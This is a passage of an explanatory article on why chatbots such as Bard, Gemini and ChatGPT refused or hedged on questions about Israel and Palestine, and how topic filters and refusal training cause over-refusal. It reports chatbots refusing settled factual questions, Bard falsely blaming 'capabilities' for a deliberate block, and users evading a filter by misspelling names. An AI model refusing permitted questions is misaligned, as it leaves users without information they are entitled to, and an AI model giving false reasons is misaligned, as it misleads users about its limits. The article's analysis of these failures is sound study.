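# When chatbots refuse to discuss Israel and Palestine: how blanket refusal works and whom it fails

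## The bias complaints and the ways a chatbot can avoid answering

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Since the war between Israel and Hamas began in October 2023, some chatbots have declined to answer almost any question about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, even simple ones such as where Gaza is. The refusals appeared in the same weeks that users were accusing ChatGPT of treating Israelis and Palestinians unequally. Developers risk such accusations when their chatbots do answer.

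### The war and its vocabulary

Hamas, the Islamist movement that then governed the Gaza Strip, led an attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The attackers killed more than 1,200 people and took hundreds hostage. Israel responded with a bombardment and invasion of Gaza, a coastal territory of some two million Palestinians. By June 2026, the death toll in Gaza was close to 73,000 and about 83 per cent of the buildings were destroyed or damaged, according to ABC Color's *Ocho meses de un alto el fuego en Gaza a la deriva* (2026). An Israeli military official cited in The Straits Times' *US-backed peacekeeping force to enter Gaza within 60 days, commander says* said around 23,000 Hamas and other fighters had been killed.

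The United States brokered a ceasefire in October 2025. Hamas handed over 20 living hostages and about 30 bodies, and Israel freed about 2,000 Palestinian prisoners. As of early December 2026, the major fighting has stopped, but Israeli strikes continue. Arab News' *Gaza authorities say Israeli strikes kill three including girl* cites an AFP tally, based on information from officials serving under Hamas, of at least 1,706 Palestinians dead since the ceasefire began. Seven Israeli soldiers and one contractor died in the same period. Israel occupies two-thirds of Gaza, and most of the population lives in the remaining third, under Hamas. President Trump's plan for Hamas to disarm, Israeli troops to withdraw and rebuilding to start has stalled, although the general who commands a new peacekeeping force said on 3 December that up to 500 of its personnel would enter within 60 days. Press accounts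 from that week differ on Hamas's position. Khaleej Times' *Foreign peacekeepers expected to enter Gaza as soon as January, sources say* (2026) reports that Hamas is rebuffing calls to disarm, while The Straits Times reports that it has accepted a plan that ties disarmament to Israeli withdrawals, and that Israel has rejected that plan.

Many of the words used to describe the conflict are disputed, because choosing one often means taking a side on a point the parties disagree about. JNS's *ISF chief says ready to receive up to 500 troops* calls Hamas "the Palestinian terrorist group", while Khaleej Times, drawing on Reuters, uses "militant". *Gaza authorities report 5,147 Israeli ceasefire violations*, from the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, calls Israel's campaign a "genocidal war", which accuses Israel of a crime under international law. Southey (2026), in *The Ceaseless Ceasefire*, puts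 even the word "ceasefire" in quotation marks, arguing that Palestinians are not now living in peace. Where to begin the story is also disputed. Kristin Bergtora Sandvik, a professor at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), dates the current war from the "terror attack" of 7 October and in her next sentence calls it a continuation of eight decades of repression and occupation. Many writers would include only one of those sentences. A chatbot that answers questions about the conflict has to make the same choices for readers of all political views.

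### The ChatGPT comparisons

In October 2023 users began posting ChatGPT's replies to two questions that differed by one word: whether Israelis deserve justice, and whether Palestinians do. VentureBeat, a technology news site, quoted both. Asked about Israelis, ChatGPT called justice "a fundamental principle that applies to all individuals and communities", but it began its reply about Palestinians by calling the matter "a complex and highly debated issue". Many people criticised OpenAI for the difference on social media, including the British-Iraqi journalist Mona Chalabi on Instagram.

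Nadi Abusaada, a Palestinian academic, asked ChatGPT a similar pair of questions about whether Israelis and Palestinians deserve to be free. According to Doha News, ChatGPT presented Israeli freedom as objective fact and Palestinian freedom as subjective opinion. Abusaada told the outlet that the answer did not surprise him, since he was used to the same bias in the mainstream media, and that correcting one tool would not fix the larger problem.

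Three health researchers repeated the exercise with ChatGPT 3.5 on 3 November 2023 and published the fullest record of the wording in International Health Policies' *What happened to “All human beings are born free”?*. Asked about Palestinians, ChatGPT replied that the question was "a matter of perspective" and that people, governments and organisations held varying opinions. Its reply about Israelis began with "Yes" and said that Israelis have the same fundamental human rights as the citizens of any other nation. Later coverage sometimes mixes up the two pairs of questions. Outlook India's *Palestinian Freedom Is 'Complex' But For Israel It's A 'Right'* attaches the "complex and highly debated" wording, which belongs to the justice question, to Abusaada's test about freedom.

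These were very informal paired-prompt tests, in which the same question is asked twice with only the named party changed. A chatbot may word its reply differently each time, and its replies also depend on what the user has already asked. By 22 October 2023, people on X were arguing over whether the order of the questions explained the different replies about whether Israelis and Palestinians deserve to be free. One user claimed that it did in a note attached to a post about the two replies. A second note, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), responded that even in the first user's example, the reply about Israelis ended by affirming that they deserve to be free, which the reply about Palestinians had not done when that question came first. The health researchers retrieved several versions of the answers and judged that they did not differ substantially.

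Answers can also differ by language. In December 2023 Sandvik put the justice question to the University of Oslo's own version of ChatGPT in Norwegian and English, minutes apart. The Norwegian reply about Palestinians began with yes and listed loss of land and violations of human rights, while the English reply called the matter "subjective". But a Norwegian newspaper columnist, whose experiment had prompted Sandvik's, had asked in Norwegian and been told that justice for Palestinians was complex. Sandvik then asked in English whether each people deserves to survive. The reply about Israelis was again yes. The reply about Palestinians began with a disclaimer that a language model holds no opinions, said that all individuals have the right to survive, and ended by calling the question one "deserving empathy and consideration".

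Sandvik presents her case as a single instance, and the other examples are not much more than that. They establish that ChatGPT produced such replies, for several people in several places, and they say little about how often. People also post the striking pair and not the dull one. Still, wherever the replies in these accounts were unequal, the doubt fell on the Palestinians. (Organised audits, which ask many questions many times, are a later section's subject.)

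The campaigners Doha News interviewed blamed the unequal wording on the models' training text, which they said is dominated by Western and Israeli accounts, at least in English. Mohamed (2023), in *How Biased is ChatGPT When Discussing the Palestine-Israel Issue?*, made a similar point for the Malaysian news agency Bernama and added that the training data of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, ended in January 2022. If that date is right, the unequal wording probably owed little to coverage of the war and more to older writing about the conflict or to choices OpenAI made when it tuned the model. None of these accounts is enough to separate those last two causes.

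### Refusal, deflection and hedging

ChatGPT refused none of these questions, but it *hedged* on the Palestinian half of each pair, meaning it engaged with the question without committing to an answer. "A matter of perspective" is a real example. Hedging is sometimes appropriate. If a user asks which side bears more blame for the failure of a particular round of peace talks, the most accurate reply may be one that only sets out the disagreement. The complaint in October 2023 was that ChatGPT hedged about Palestinians on a point it treated as self-evident for Israelis.

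*Deflection* is a reply that gives no answer and sends the user elsewhere. For example, a user might ask how many people live in Gaza, and the chatbot might reply, "I can't help with that right now. Try a web search."

A *blanket refusal* is a rule or habit by which a chatbot declines every question on a topic. In another invented case, a user asks which sea Gaza borders, and the chatbot replies, "I'm not able to discuss this subject." One such reply proves little, since chatbots sometimes decline a single harmless question. The user would need to ask several more, perhaps about food, rivers or the year Israel was founded, and get the same reply each time. Google's chatbot Bard did this in October 2023, declining even to answer "where is Israel?".

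The terms overlap somewhat. "Blanket refusal" describes the range of questions a rule covers, while "deflection" describes the form of a single reply, so a company can carry out a blanket refusal by deflecting every question to its search engine. Hedging differs more from both, because the user gets at least some sentences about the subject.

### Four types of question

Whether any of these replies is reasonable depends on what the user asked. Questions about the conflict fall into four types.

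A *settled fact* has an answer that informed people on all sides accept and that will be the same next month. Examples are the location of Gaza, on the Mediterranean coast between Israel and Egypt, and the date of the Hamas attack. Sources can differ slightly even on facts like these (ABC Color counts the ceasefire from 11 October 2025 and Yeni Şafak from the 10th), but nobody's political position depends on the difference.

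A *changing fact* also has an answer, but the answer goes out of date and often depends on who did the counting. The current death toll is an example. Sandvik wrote in mid-December 2023 that just under 20,000 Palestinians had been killed; the figure was near 73,000 in June 2026 and above 74,000 by that autumn. A chatbot that cannot search the web and whose training ended in any of those months will give a number that was right then but has since gone out of date, so a useful reply gives the figure's date and source.

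A *contested label* is a term whose use is disputed, such as "terrorist group" for Hamas. People who agree on what Hamas members did on 7 October may still disagree about the term, or about whether it also fits an organisation that governed a territory and ran its ministries. Part of the question is settled fact, because governments publish lists of the groups they designate. A chatbot can report that the United States and Israel designate Hamas as a terrorist organisation, and that some other states do not, without adopting or rejecting the label itself.

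A *request for a verdict* asks the chatbot to judge, as in "Who is to blame for the war?" For *What Do The Major Generative Search Engines Say About Hamas Attacking Israel*, the GDELT Project asked several systems whether the Hamas attack was justified and whether Israel's conduct in Gaza has included war crimes. The project chose these questions because they divide American voters. Both questions invite the system to take a side, but there is a body of law on war crimes, and a chatbot can report what courts and investigators have found.

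Some real questions fit more than one type. Someone who asks "How many people has the genocide killed?" is requesting a changing fact and also assuming a contested label, so a chatbot that gives only the number may seem to have accepted the label.

The "deserve" questions are awkward in the same way, which partly explains the anger. On its face, "Do Palestinians deserve to be free?" is a question of principle, and the health researchers pointed to the first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, under which all human beings are born free and equal. Read that way, the answer is yes for anybody. But the question can also be read as being about statehood, borders and the end of the occupation, which is much closer to a request for a verdict. ChatGPT's replies fit the universal reading when the question named Israelis and the political reading when it named Palestinians. A developer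 could defend either reading, but switching between them seems hard to defend.

### Why refusing appeals to a company

Repairing one pair of answers would not have ended the complaints, because they come from opposite directions, and changes that satisfied one side would probably draw objections from the other. Egyptian Streets' *Why Do ChatGPT and Gemini Refuse to Condemn Israel* (2024) argues that chatbots avoid directly condemning Israel's actions, in contrast to the language they use about Russia's war against Ukraine. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American outlet, objected that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini named Al Jazeera among the reliable sources on the Middle East, and that Gemini added outlets the Free Beacon considers anti-Israel. It also objected that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, listed the Palestinian Authority's news agency but no Israeli government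 source. In Israel Today's *AI dilemma*, a writer who had questioned ChatGPT about 7 October concluded that its makers' subjective decisions had shaped the replies.

To make these complaints, people copy a sentence, an adjective or a list of sources from one reply and compare it with another. A refusal contains no sentence that can be quoted as bias, and if a chatbot gives the same refusal whichever people the user names, a paired-prompt test produces two identical replies. Hedging doesn't give a company the same protection. OpenAI's "complex and highly debated" was presumably the cautious option, but it was still quoted as bias. Refusing also saves a company from the embarrassment of giving outdated facts, which was a concern in 2023, when, as the GDELT Project noted, ChatGPT and its competitor Claude had no access to current news.

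This explanation is inferred from companies' incentives, and no company is known to have given it as its motive. VentureBeat guessed that Google had "perhaps" wanted to sidestep the controversy over ChatGPT's answers, but it published before Google had replied to its questions. Refusing would also protect a company from bias complaints only as long as the chatbot refused evenly. If it declined to discuss Palestinians but still answered questions about Israelis, critics would have a starker contrast than the pair of answers Chalabi posted.

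## Google's block on the topic in Bard and Gemini, 2023 to today

Google's chatbot has the best-documented record of refusing to discuss the conflict. Google introduced it as Bard in March 2023 and renamed it Gemini in February 2024. In October 2023 Bard refused questions about either Israel or Palestine. By spring 2024 it answered simple questions about Israel but refused the same questions about Palestine.

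### Bard stops answering, October 2023

Peli Greitzer, a literary theorist, discovered the block and posted about it on X. VentureBeat reported that Bard would not answer any question about Israel or Palestine, including questions unrelated to the war. Bard also declined when the site asked it to describe the current situation in Israel and Palestine, but gave a fairly long summary when asked the same about Russia and Ukraine.

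Dan Schneider of the Media Research Center, a conservative American group that campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias in the media, tried more questions and published the results in the New York Post. According to Fox News, Bard declined to answer "What is Hamas?" and "Is Hamas a terrorist organization?" It also failed to name the capital of Israel, though it named the capitals of Lebanon, Egypt, Syria and Jordan. ChatGPT answered the terrorism question by listing governments that consider Hamas a terrorist organisation.

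These questions differ more than the coverage suggested. Countries disagree about Israel's capital, since Israel claims Jerusalem while most governments keep their embassies in Tel Aviv. "What is Hamas?" has a factual answer, but it raises the contested question of how to label the group. Google may have had some reason to be careful about these two questions, although a sentence or two of explanation would have dealt with either. Its refusal to say where Israel is located is harder to explain, because the location is a settled fact.

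Bard was less unusual in refusing to give verdicts. The GDELT Project found that Bard refused to answer whether Hamas was justified in attacking Israel, or whether Israel had committed war crimes in Gaza. Anthropic's Claude also refused the question about Hamas, and ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing called that question subjective.

Bard also gave a false reason for its refusals. It replied to "What is Hamas?" that the question was "outside of my capabilities", and CyberGuy's *Why is Google’s AI chatbot dodging Israel-Hamas conflict questions?* quotes a reply in which Bard claimed to lack the capacity to understand the question. But Bard answered similar questions about other countries, and Google had turned off its answers about this conflict. Users who believed the replies would have mistaken the company's decision for a limit of the software.

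A Google spokesperson told Fox News that Bard was still an experiment and might make mistakes about "escalating conflicts or security issues", so the company had set up "temporary guardrails" to disable its responses to related questions. Google did not mention complaints of bias, which VentureBeat guessed were the motive.

Google had grounds to worry about errors. Critics had already caught Bard getting a fact wrong about the James Webb Space Telescope, and the news from a war changes by the hour. But this explains only part of what Bard did. The war in Ukraine also produced new facts every day, and Bard summarised it. There was also little risk that Bard would put Israel in the wrong place. Google may simply have blocked the whole topic because that was quicker than deciding which questions were safe. (The next section describes how such filters work.)

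Greitzer called the block "probably better than the alternative", though also "a bold choice". VentureBeat took the alternative to be something like ChatGPT's unequal replies about justice. On that reading, silence about both peoples is better than unequal answers. This argument is reasonable for requests for a verdict and for questions of principle. It is much weaker for "Where is Israel?", because ChatGPT's critics had not complained about its geography. VentureBeat was more doubtful about the block, and argued that Google was undermining its own mission to make the world's information accessible.

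### A partial return, November 2023

Google loosened the block within weeks. *Google's Bard breaks silence on Israel-Hamas war* (2023), a review by the Israeli news site Ynet, found that Bard still refused direct questions about the war and sent users to Google Search, but now answered a vaguer question, "What's going on in Israel?"

The answer was badly wrong. Bard said the conflict began on 7 October after Hamas fired rockets at Israeli cities. It left out the massacre that day and the roughly 240 people Hamas had taken to Gaza as hostages. It also said that, as of 5 November, the war had killed more than 2,000 people in Gaza and more than 100 Israelis. By then Hamas was reporting more than 9,000 dead in Gaza, and Israel about 1,400 dead from the attack, a count it later lowered to about 1,200.

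Bard also deflected Ynet's question about the hostages, calling the conflict complex and fast-changing and recommending Google Search. When Ynet pressed it on the 1,400 victims, Bard said that more than 1,400 Israeli civilians had died in suicide bombings and other attacks since 2000. It seems to have taken the number from the question and applied it to different killings.

Ynet's review covers only a handful of questions, but it is the best evidence available for the reason Google gave in October. Bard did make serious mistakes about the war. One reply left out the massacre of Israelis and most of the Palestinian dead, which would have angered people on both sides. Google responded much as it had to Fox News, saying that Bard was experimental and might make errors about current events. Ynet could not see why Bard had made these errors when it could get current information from Google's own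 search engine.

The partial block also seems to have misled users who asked vaguely. They got a death toll less than a quarter of the reported one, with a recent date that made it look reliable, while users who asked directly about the war got a link to Google Search, where current reports were easy to find.

Bard would even give opinions on the war if a user asked in the right form. International Policy Digest's *Google's Bard Is Dancing Around the War in Gaza* tested how far Bard agreed with statements about the conflict. Olaf Scholz, then the German chancellor, had said that Israel was guided by humanitarian principles and that its army would respect international law. Bard completely disagreed in 46 per cent of its answers and otherwise took no position. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had said that Palestinians had lived under 56 years of "suffocating occupation", and Bard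 agreed every time. Both men spoke in late October, so Google may already have been relaxing the rule by the time of the test. Even so, if Google had blocked the topic to stay out of trouble, it would not have wanted Bard to judge the German chancellor's statements.

### Israel but not Palestine, 2024

Bad answers continued after Bard became Gemini, and in at least one case Google responded by promising more deflection. In early 2024 the Media Research Center complained that Gemini had cast doubt on whether Hamas committed sexual violence during the attack. NewsBusters' *MRC Catches Google AI Questioning Hamas Sex Assault*, published on the centre's own website, quotes a Google spokesperson who conceded that Gemini "got this wrong" and said the company would aim to point people to Google Search for up-to-date information. The centre is a partisan organisation that looks for findings like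 this, but the reply it quotes came from Google. The reply also suggests that it is hard to tell whether Google deflects to avoid errors or to avoid accusations of bias, because Gemini's answer was factually wrong and was also the kind that people would quote as evidence of bias against Israelis.

Around March 2024, a reporter tested Gemini with basic questions for 404 Media's *Google’s Gemini AI Doesn’t Want to Talk About Palestine*. Gemini answered "where is Israel?" and "what is Israel?", but it recommended Google Search when asked "where is Palestine?" or "what is Palestine?" It also gave the location of Tel Aviv but refused to give Gaza's. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot both said where Palestine is, though Copilot also included a map of Palestine, Texas.

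This test paired prompts about settled facts, so it avoids the ambiguity of the "deserve" questions. "Where is Palestine?" is perhaps slightly harder than "where is Israel?", since some governments do not recognise a Palestinian state and a careful answer might mention that. That reason for treating the two questions differently does not apply to Gaza and Tel Aviv, because nobody disputes where either is.

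It is unclear how Google's chatbot went from refusing questions about both peoples to refusing questions about only one. Google may have lifted the restriction on the word "Israel" and left it on "Palestine" and "Gaza". TechCrunch, a technology news site, had speculated in February that the word "Palestine" was why Gemini would not give updates on the conflict. Google did not immediately respond to 404 Media, and nothing public shows whether it intended the difference.

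A larger comparison followed within weeks, when Zeff and Germain put 20 controversial prompts to five chatbots for *We Tested AI Censorship*, an article on the technology site Gizmodo. Gemini declined 10 of them and Grok declined none. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI each declined the same three, which concerned pornographic websites, hotwiring a car and extracting the drug DMT. Gemini also declined those three, and it was the only chatbot to decline the other seven. These included "Where is Gaza", which every other chatbot answered in detail, and questions about whether undocumented immigrants help America's GDP and whether Donald Trump is a fascist.

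Gemini did answer a question about the slogan of the Houthis, the Yemeni armed movement. The slogan calls for death to Israel. It is hard to think of a sensible policy on sensitive subjects that would allow this question and forbid one about where Gaza is.

Zeff and Germain say their test was not meant to be conclusive. They chose subjects on which a company might not want to make a statement, so Gemini's refusal rate of one half doesn't measure how often it refused ordinary users. In February Google had switched off Gemini's image generator after users found that it seemed reluctant to depict white people, even when they asked for British kings or Nazi soldiers. Many of them accused Google of a political agenda. Zeff and Germain thought the chatbot's restrictions would probably last only until that controversy faded.

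Gemini's refusals on this subject lasted at least until August. When Egyptian Streets asked Gemini about the need to condemn Russia's policies in Ukraine, it wrote that the international community must continue to condemn Russia. When the magazine asked the same question about Israel's war on Gaza, Gemini refused to answer and suggested Google Search.

Gemini refused unusually often on at least one unrelated subject. *Hermit Kingdom Through the Lens of Multiple Perspectives* (2025) compared several language models on questions about North Korea and found that Gemini refused much more often than the others in every language. It did so even on topics the researchers classed as verified, where no other model refused anything. The researchers suggest that strict safety guardrails are the likely cause. This makes it less likely that Google singled out Israel and Palestine for refusal, but it does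 not explain why Gemini could locate one and not the other.

### The restriction on election questions

Google dealt with elections in much the same way. In December 2023 it announced limits on what its chatbot would say about elections in the United States, and in March 2024 it extended them to elections around the world. AllSides' *Google restricts AI chatbot Gemini from answering queries on global elections*, which reproduces a Reuters report, gives the stock reply that Gemini was "still learning how to answer this question" and that the user should try Google Search in the meantime.

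TechCrunch found that the same message appeared in India when users asked about political parties, candidates or politicians. The change came days after the Indian government told technology firms to get its permission before launching new AI models. Users could sometimes get past the restriction by misspelling a name. Google said it was acting "out of an abundance of caution", the phrase it had used about Bard and the war.

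The rule covered more than voting. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, Gemini refused to discuss the shooting, replying that it could not help with "elections and political figures". A Google spokesperson said in Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt* (2024) that Gemini was "responding as intended". Android Police's *Google is limiting what Gemini says about elections* reported in August that Gemini would not even name the candidates in a given race. Google again said the reason was that AI can make mistakes, particularly as news breaks.

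The restriction was also uneven. *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024), a study in which chatbots scored the parties standing in that year's European elections, put 24 prompts to Gemini for each of 20 European Union member states. Gemini answered 17 of the prompts about Cyprus, 11 about Germany and only one about Poland. For 18 of the 20 countries, it answered fewer than half. Google had announced a single worldwide rule, and it is hard to see why one rule would produce such different results for Cyprus and Poland.

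The election rule gives limited support to Google's account of the earlier block. Google applied the same method and justification to a subject unrelated to Israel or Palestine, but elections attract accusations of bias at least as readily as wars do. In 2024, a question about Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, could in principle have triggered either rule, and a user who received the stock reply would not have known which.

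Google kept the election rule after the American election was over. NewsBusters' *Google AI Undermines Trump’s Inauguration in Latest Act of Defiance* (2025) reports that on the day of the inauguration in January 2025, Gemini would not give the time, day or place of the ceremony, while ChatGPT and Grok did. Android Authority's *Censorship* (2025), published that March, found that Gemini would not name the presidents of various countries, including the United States and Germany, but would explain the dispute between China and Taiwan, setting out each side's position in a way the reviewer thought objective.

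The reviewer had first asked Gemini which subjects it avoided. Its list included hate speech, malicious code and impersonating real people, but not politics, which it then refused to discuss. Gemini's description of its own limits, like Bard's claims about its capabilities, was a poor guide to what Google had restricted.

### What Gemini does in 2026

By 2026 Google had largely reversed its position on elections. In September Laurie Richardson, Google's vice president for trust and safety, announced tools to connect voters with official information in Google's search products and the Gemini app (Richardson, 2026, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*). In *AI Election Policy*, Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) compared the main AI companies' published policies and found a general move towards answering questions about voting procedures and candidates. They did not test whether the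 chatbots followed the policies.

Some small tests suggest that Gemini at least partly follows the new policy. In late October, TheWrap's *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (2026) reported that Gemini named Joe Biden as the winner of the 2020 election and gave the vote totals. In June 2024, Gemini had refused to answer the same question and sent people to Google Search. This time AI Mode, the chatbot-like feature in Google Search, sent users to government websites without naming Biden. IBTimes UK's *Trump Boasted Google 'Kisses My Ass'* reports that Google blamed a technical problem and said it was working on a fix, although AI Mode's own explanation had been that it applied strict "safety filters" to sensitive election topics.

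Gemini still avoids some political questions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots on two quizzes that place people on a partisan scale, and Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. The tests took place no earlier than late September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Refusing to take a quiz about political opinions is a much narrower restriction than refusing to name a president.

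There is less evidence about Israel and Palestine. Nobody appears to have put 404 Media's questions to the Gemini app again in 2026 and published the results, so there is no direct evidence of whether it will now say where Gaza or Palestine is. Google also does not appear to have announced when the "temporary guardrails" of October 2023 ended, or whether all of them did.

However, several signs suggest that the blanket refusal has ended. The earliest is a conversation from July 2025 that Clay (2025) posted on a personal blog. He asked Gemini whether Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. Gemini answered at length, noting that no international court had issued a final ruling, that many legal experts and human rights organisations thought the definition was met, and that Israel vehemently denied the charge. When Clay asked for a yes or no, Gemini said that nobody could answer the question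 definitively. It hedged on a contested label, but only after giving him a good deal of information. A year earlier, it had refused to answer Egyptian Streets' prompt about the war at all.

Researchers who have questioned the underlying model directly have got answers without difficulty. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models which side is justified in the conflict, whether Palestinians are oppressed and whether they are entitled to their land. They put each question in three wordings and used a smaller language model to classify the replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the Palestinian side on all three questions, whatever the wording, and so did nearly all the other models. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) asked four models for their positions on United Nations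 resolutions, and all four, including Gemini, supported a 2024 resolution reaffirming the Palestinians' right to self-determination and to an independent state.

Results like these are limited evidence about the Gemini app, because Alali and colleagues reached Gemini through its application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to a model without going through the consumer app. If Google applies a topic filter only in the app, researchers who use the API will never encounter it. Some of the prompts also listed the two sides and asked the model to pick one, which people rarely do in ordinary conversation. The study shows that the model can answer questions on the subject and even pick a side, but not that a user of the app would see such an answer.

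Two accounts from 2026 come closer to ordinary use. In June, David Horovitz, the editor of The Times of Israel, published *Seeking information, finding hallucination and fabrication* (Horovitz, 2026), a long exchange with Gemini about Israeli news. Gemini answered him but got things wrong. It eventually advised him to tell it explicitly to check facts with a live search, and never to trust an AI's unverified memory for quotations or data. This is one editor's experience, but it shows the same weakness Google gave as its reason for the block in 2023.

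In August the Indian newspaper Madhyamam reported complaints that Google's AI responds to questions about Israeli suffering with sympathy, but to questions about Palestinians or other Muslims with defensive language and warnings about risk (*Muslim 'Danger', Israeli 'Shared Humanity'?*). The complaints also mention restrictions on Palestinian subjects, so some refusals may remain. But they are mainly about the tone of the answers Google's AI now gives, like the October 2023 complaints about ChatGPT.

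## How a topic block is built and why it catches the wrong questions

Google said in October 2023 that it had disabled Bard's answers about the war, but it did not say how. *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developers of popular models keep most technical details of their safeguards private.

The general design is well known, though. A chatbot is a language model with ordinary software around it, and a company can block a question in either. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, call a layer on top of the model "active" moderation and changes to the model itself "passive" moderation. Active moderation includes *topic filters*, which block prompts or replies by keyword or by a classifier's judgment. Passive moderation includes *refusal training*, which teaches the model to decline certain requests.

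### The places where a question can stop

Suppose a user types "Where is Gaza?" into an app that has every kind of check, which few apps would need for one topic.

The app might first check the prompt against a list of keywords. If the prompt contains a listed word, such as "Gaza", the app sends a prewritten reply and the language model never receives the question. An engineer can add or delete a word in minutes, which makes a list attractive in a crisis. The sign of a keyword list is an identical reply to questions that have only a name in common.

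A classifier is a model, usually a small one, that sorts text into categories it has learned from examples. It scores the prompt, sometimes together with the earlier conversation, giving, for example, an estimated 80 per cent chance that the user wants a political verdict. The company picks a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it. *Chatbots*, a July 2024 report by Romano, Stanusch and colleagues from the research group AI Forensics, describes chatbot moderation in these terms. The company can change the threshold in moments, but adding a category requires new examples and more training. The user again sees a fixed reply or an error message. Blocking is less consistent than with a keyword list, because two questions about Gaza can score differently.

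If the prompt passes both checks, the app sends it to the language model together with the developer's standing instructions, usually called a system prompt. These instructions are ordinary text that the user normally does not see, such as "Do not discuss the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Suggest a web search." A company can rewrite them as quickly as a keyword list. But the model writes each reply anew, so the wording of refusals tends to vary, and it may occasionally answer the question anyway.

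Refusal training works more slowly. The developer shows the model examples of prompts with suitable refusals, or has people rate its replies and adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. The model learns a tendency to decline that nobody can look up in a list, and changing it takes more training and testing. The model also generalises from its examples, so one that has learned to decline requests to praise an attack on civilians may also decline to describe the attack. This is *over-refusal*, the refusal of a harmless question because it resembles one the developer wants refused.

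When a request is near the edge of what a model has learned to refuse, the model can refuse it on one attempt and comply on another. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) reports on a test that asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to repeat the text of several Wikipedia articles, with 100 attempts per article. The model refused "History of abortion" every time, "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times and "Skilled worker" never.

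Finally, the app can run the finished reply through a filter, often along with the prompt, before the user sees it. If the filter blocks the reply, the app shows a fixed message instead. The company can change this filter as quickly as the ones at the start. In an app that displays text while the model is still writing, the user may see a partial answer disappear. ChatGPT appears to check both the prompt and the reply. Dai and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, believe it runs both through a classifier that OpenAI also offers to outside developers, and shows the reply only if neither is flagged.

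### How outsiders work out which layer stopped a question

Researchers cannot see these layers, so they look at the form of the refusal. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three forms. An *error refusal* is an error message in place of a reply. A *canned refusal* is a preset text, which the researchers detect by counting how often clearly different prompts get identical wording. Every other refusal is a *generated refusal*. The researchers assume that error messages and canned texts come from filters outside the model, and that generated refusals come from the model's training.

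They applied this to 14 models, counting two configurations of Gemini separately. The prompts asked for information about 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. Of about 156,000 replies, 3.3 per cent were refusals. Only Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek returned error messages. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, gave canned texts, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan occasionally did too. Every model produced some generated refusals.

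All of these refusals are what Noels and colleagues call *hard censorship*. They use *soft censorship* for a reply that answers the question but omits an important point, defined as one that at least 80 per cent of the models mention. (They use the word "censorship" loosely and do not claim to know anyone's intentions.) Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to describe Chinese political figures, but it often omitted such points about them. An audit that counted only refusals would have rated it well. Such an audit would also favour a company that replaced a blanket refusal with thin answers. The soft-censorship measure has weaknesses too, because the models that set the standard are mostly Western and models that write short answers tend to omit more.

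Comparing an app with the API to the same model gives another clue. Romano and colleagues found that Gemini's web version blocked 98 per cent of their election prompts, while Google had not put the same safeguards on the API. That suggests Google had added something to the app and left the model alone. The addition could be a filter or a standing instruction, since neither would reach people who use the API. Identically worded refusals make a filter more likely, and the web page's code can also point to one. Stanusch and colleagues report that the code of Microsoft's Copilot pointed to a separate layer that Microsoft had added in May 2024 to block election prompts.

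Noels and colleagues made a similar comparison within the API, running Gemini once with nearly all of its safety filters off and once with Google's default settings, which they assumed app users get. Gemini refused clearly more often with the default settings, and many of the extra refusals were error messages. But they list an experimental version of Gemini for one run and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the other, so some of the difference may come from using different models.

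None of these clues is conclusive. Training can also produce near-identical refusals. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* that GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models often refused with much the same wording, and they suggest that cruder safety training may be the cause.

Speed is even weaker evidence of which layer caused a refusal, because a two-line refusal takes less time to write than a page of text, whichever layer caused it. In more than 700,000 replies from 15 models, Lipphardt and colleagues found that refusals and evasive answers were about half as long as other replies on average and arrived faster. They take this as a sign that companies filter early.

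Downloadable models allow a better test, because they come without the company's own filters. Lipphardt and colleagues ran DeepSeek on their own servers and found that it gave evasive or incomplete answers 15 per cent more often than it did through the company's API. This suggests that much of DeepSeek's evasiveness comes from its training. Nobody can run this test on Bard or the Gemini app, because Google has not released the models behind them.

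### Palestine, Texas

Bard's block in October 2023 appears to have worked by matching words. International Policy Digest quotes a report in Globely News, dated 16 October, that Bard would not respond to prompts containing the words "Israel" or "Palestine", including prompts about Palestine, Texas. Nobody trying to stop a chatbot from discussing a war would choose to block questions about a small American city, but a rule that matches words would do so automatically. It would also block a question about Israel Kamakawiwoʻole, the Hawaiian singer.

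A list of two words doesn't explain all of Bard's refusals, though, because Bard also declined "What is Hamas?", which contains neither word. Google may have used a longer list, or a list together with a classifier. The refusals also varied in wording, which could mean that Google had written several stock replies or that the model was composing some of the refusals.

A classifier would usually make fewer mistakes than a keyword list, but it would still make many. In an invented example, a chatbot receives 1,000 prompts on the conflict. The company wants to refuse the 150 that ask for a verdict and answer the other 850, which ask about facts and labels. Every prompt contains at least one word on the keyword list, so a keyword rule stops all 1,000. A classifier catches 90 per cent of the 150 and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest, so it stops 135 requests for a verdict and 85 other questions.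 The last row of the table shows the same classifier after the company has lowered the threshold.

| Rule (invented figures) | Requests for a verdict stopped, of 150 | Other questions stopped, of 850 | Other questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 150 | 850 | 0 |
| Classifier | 135 | 85 | 765 |
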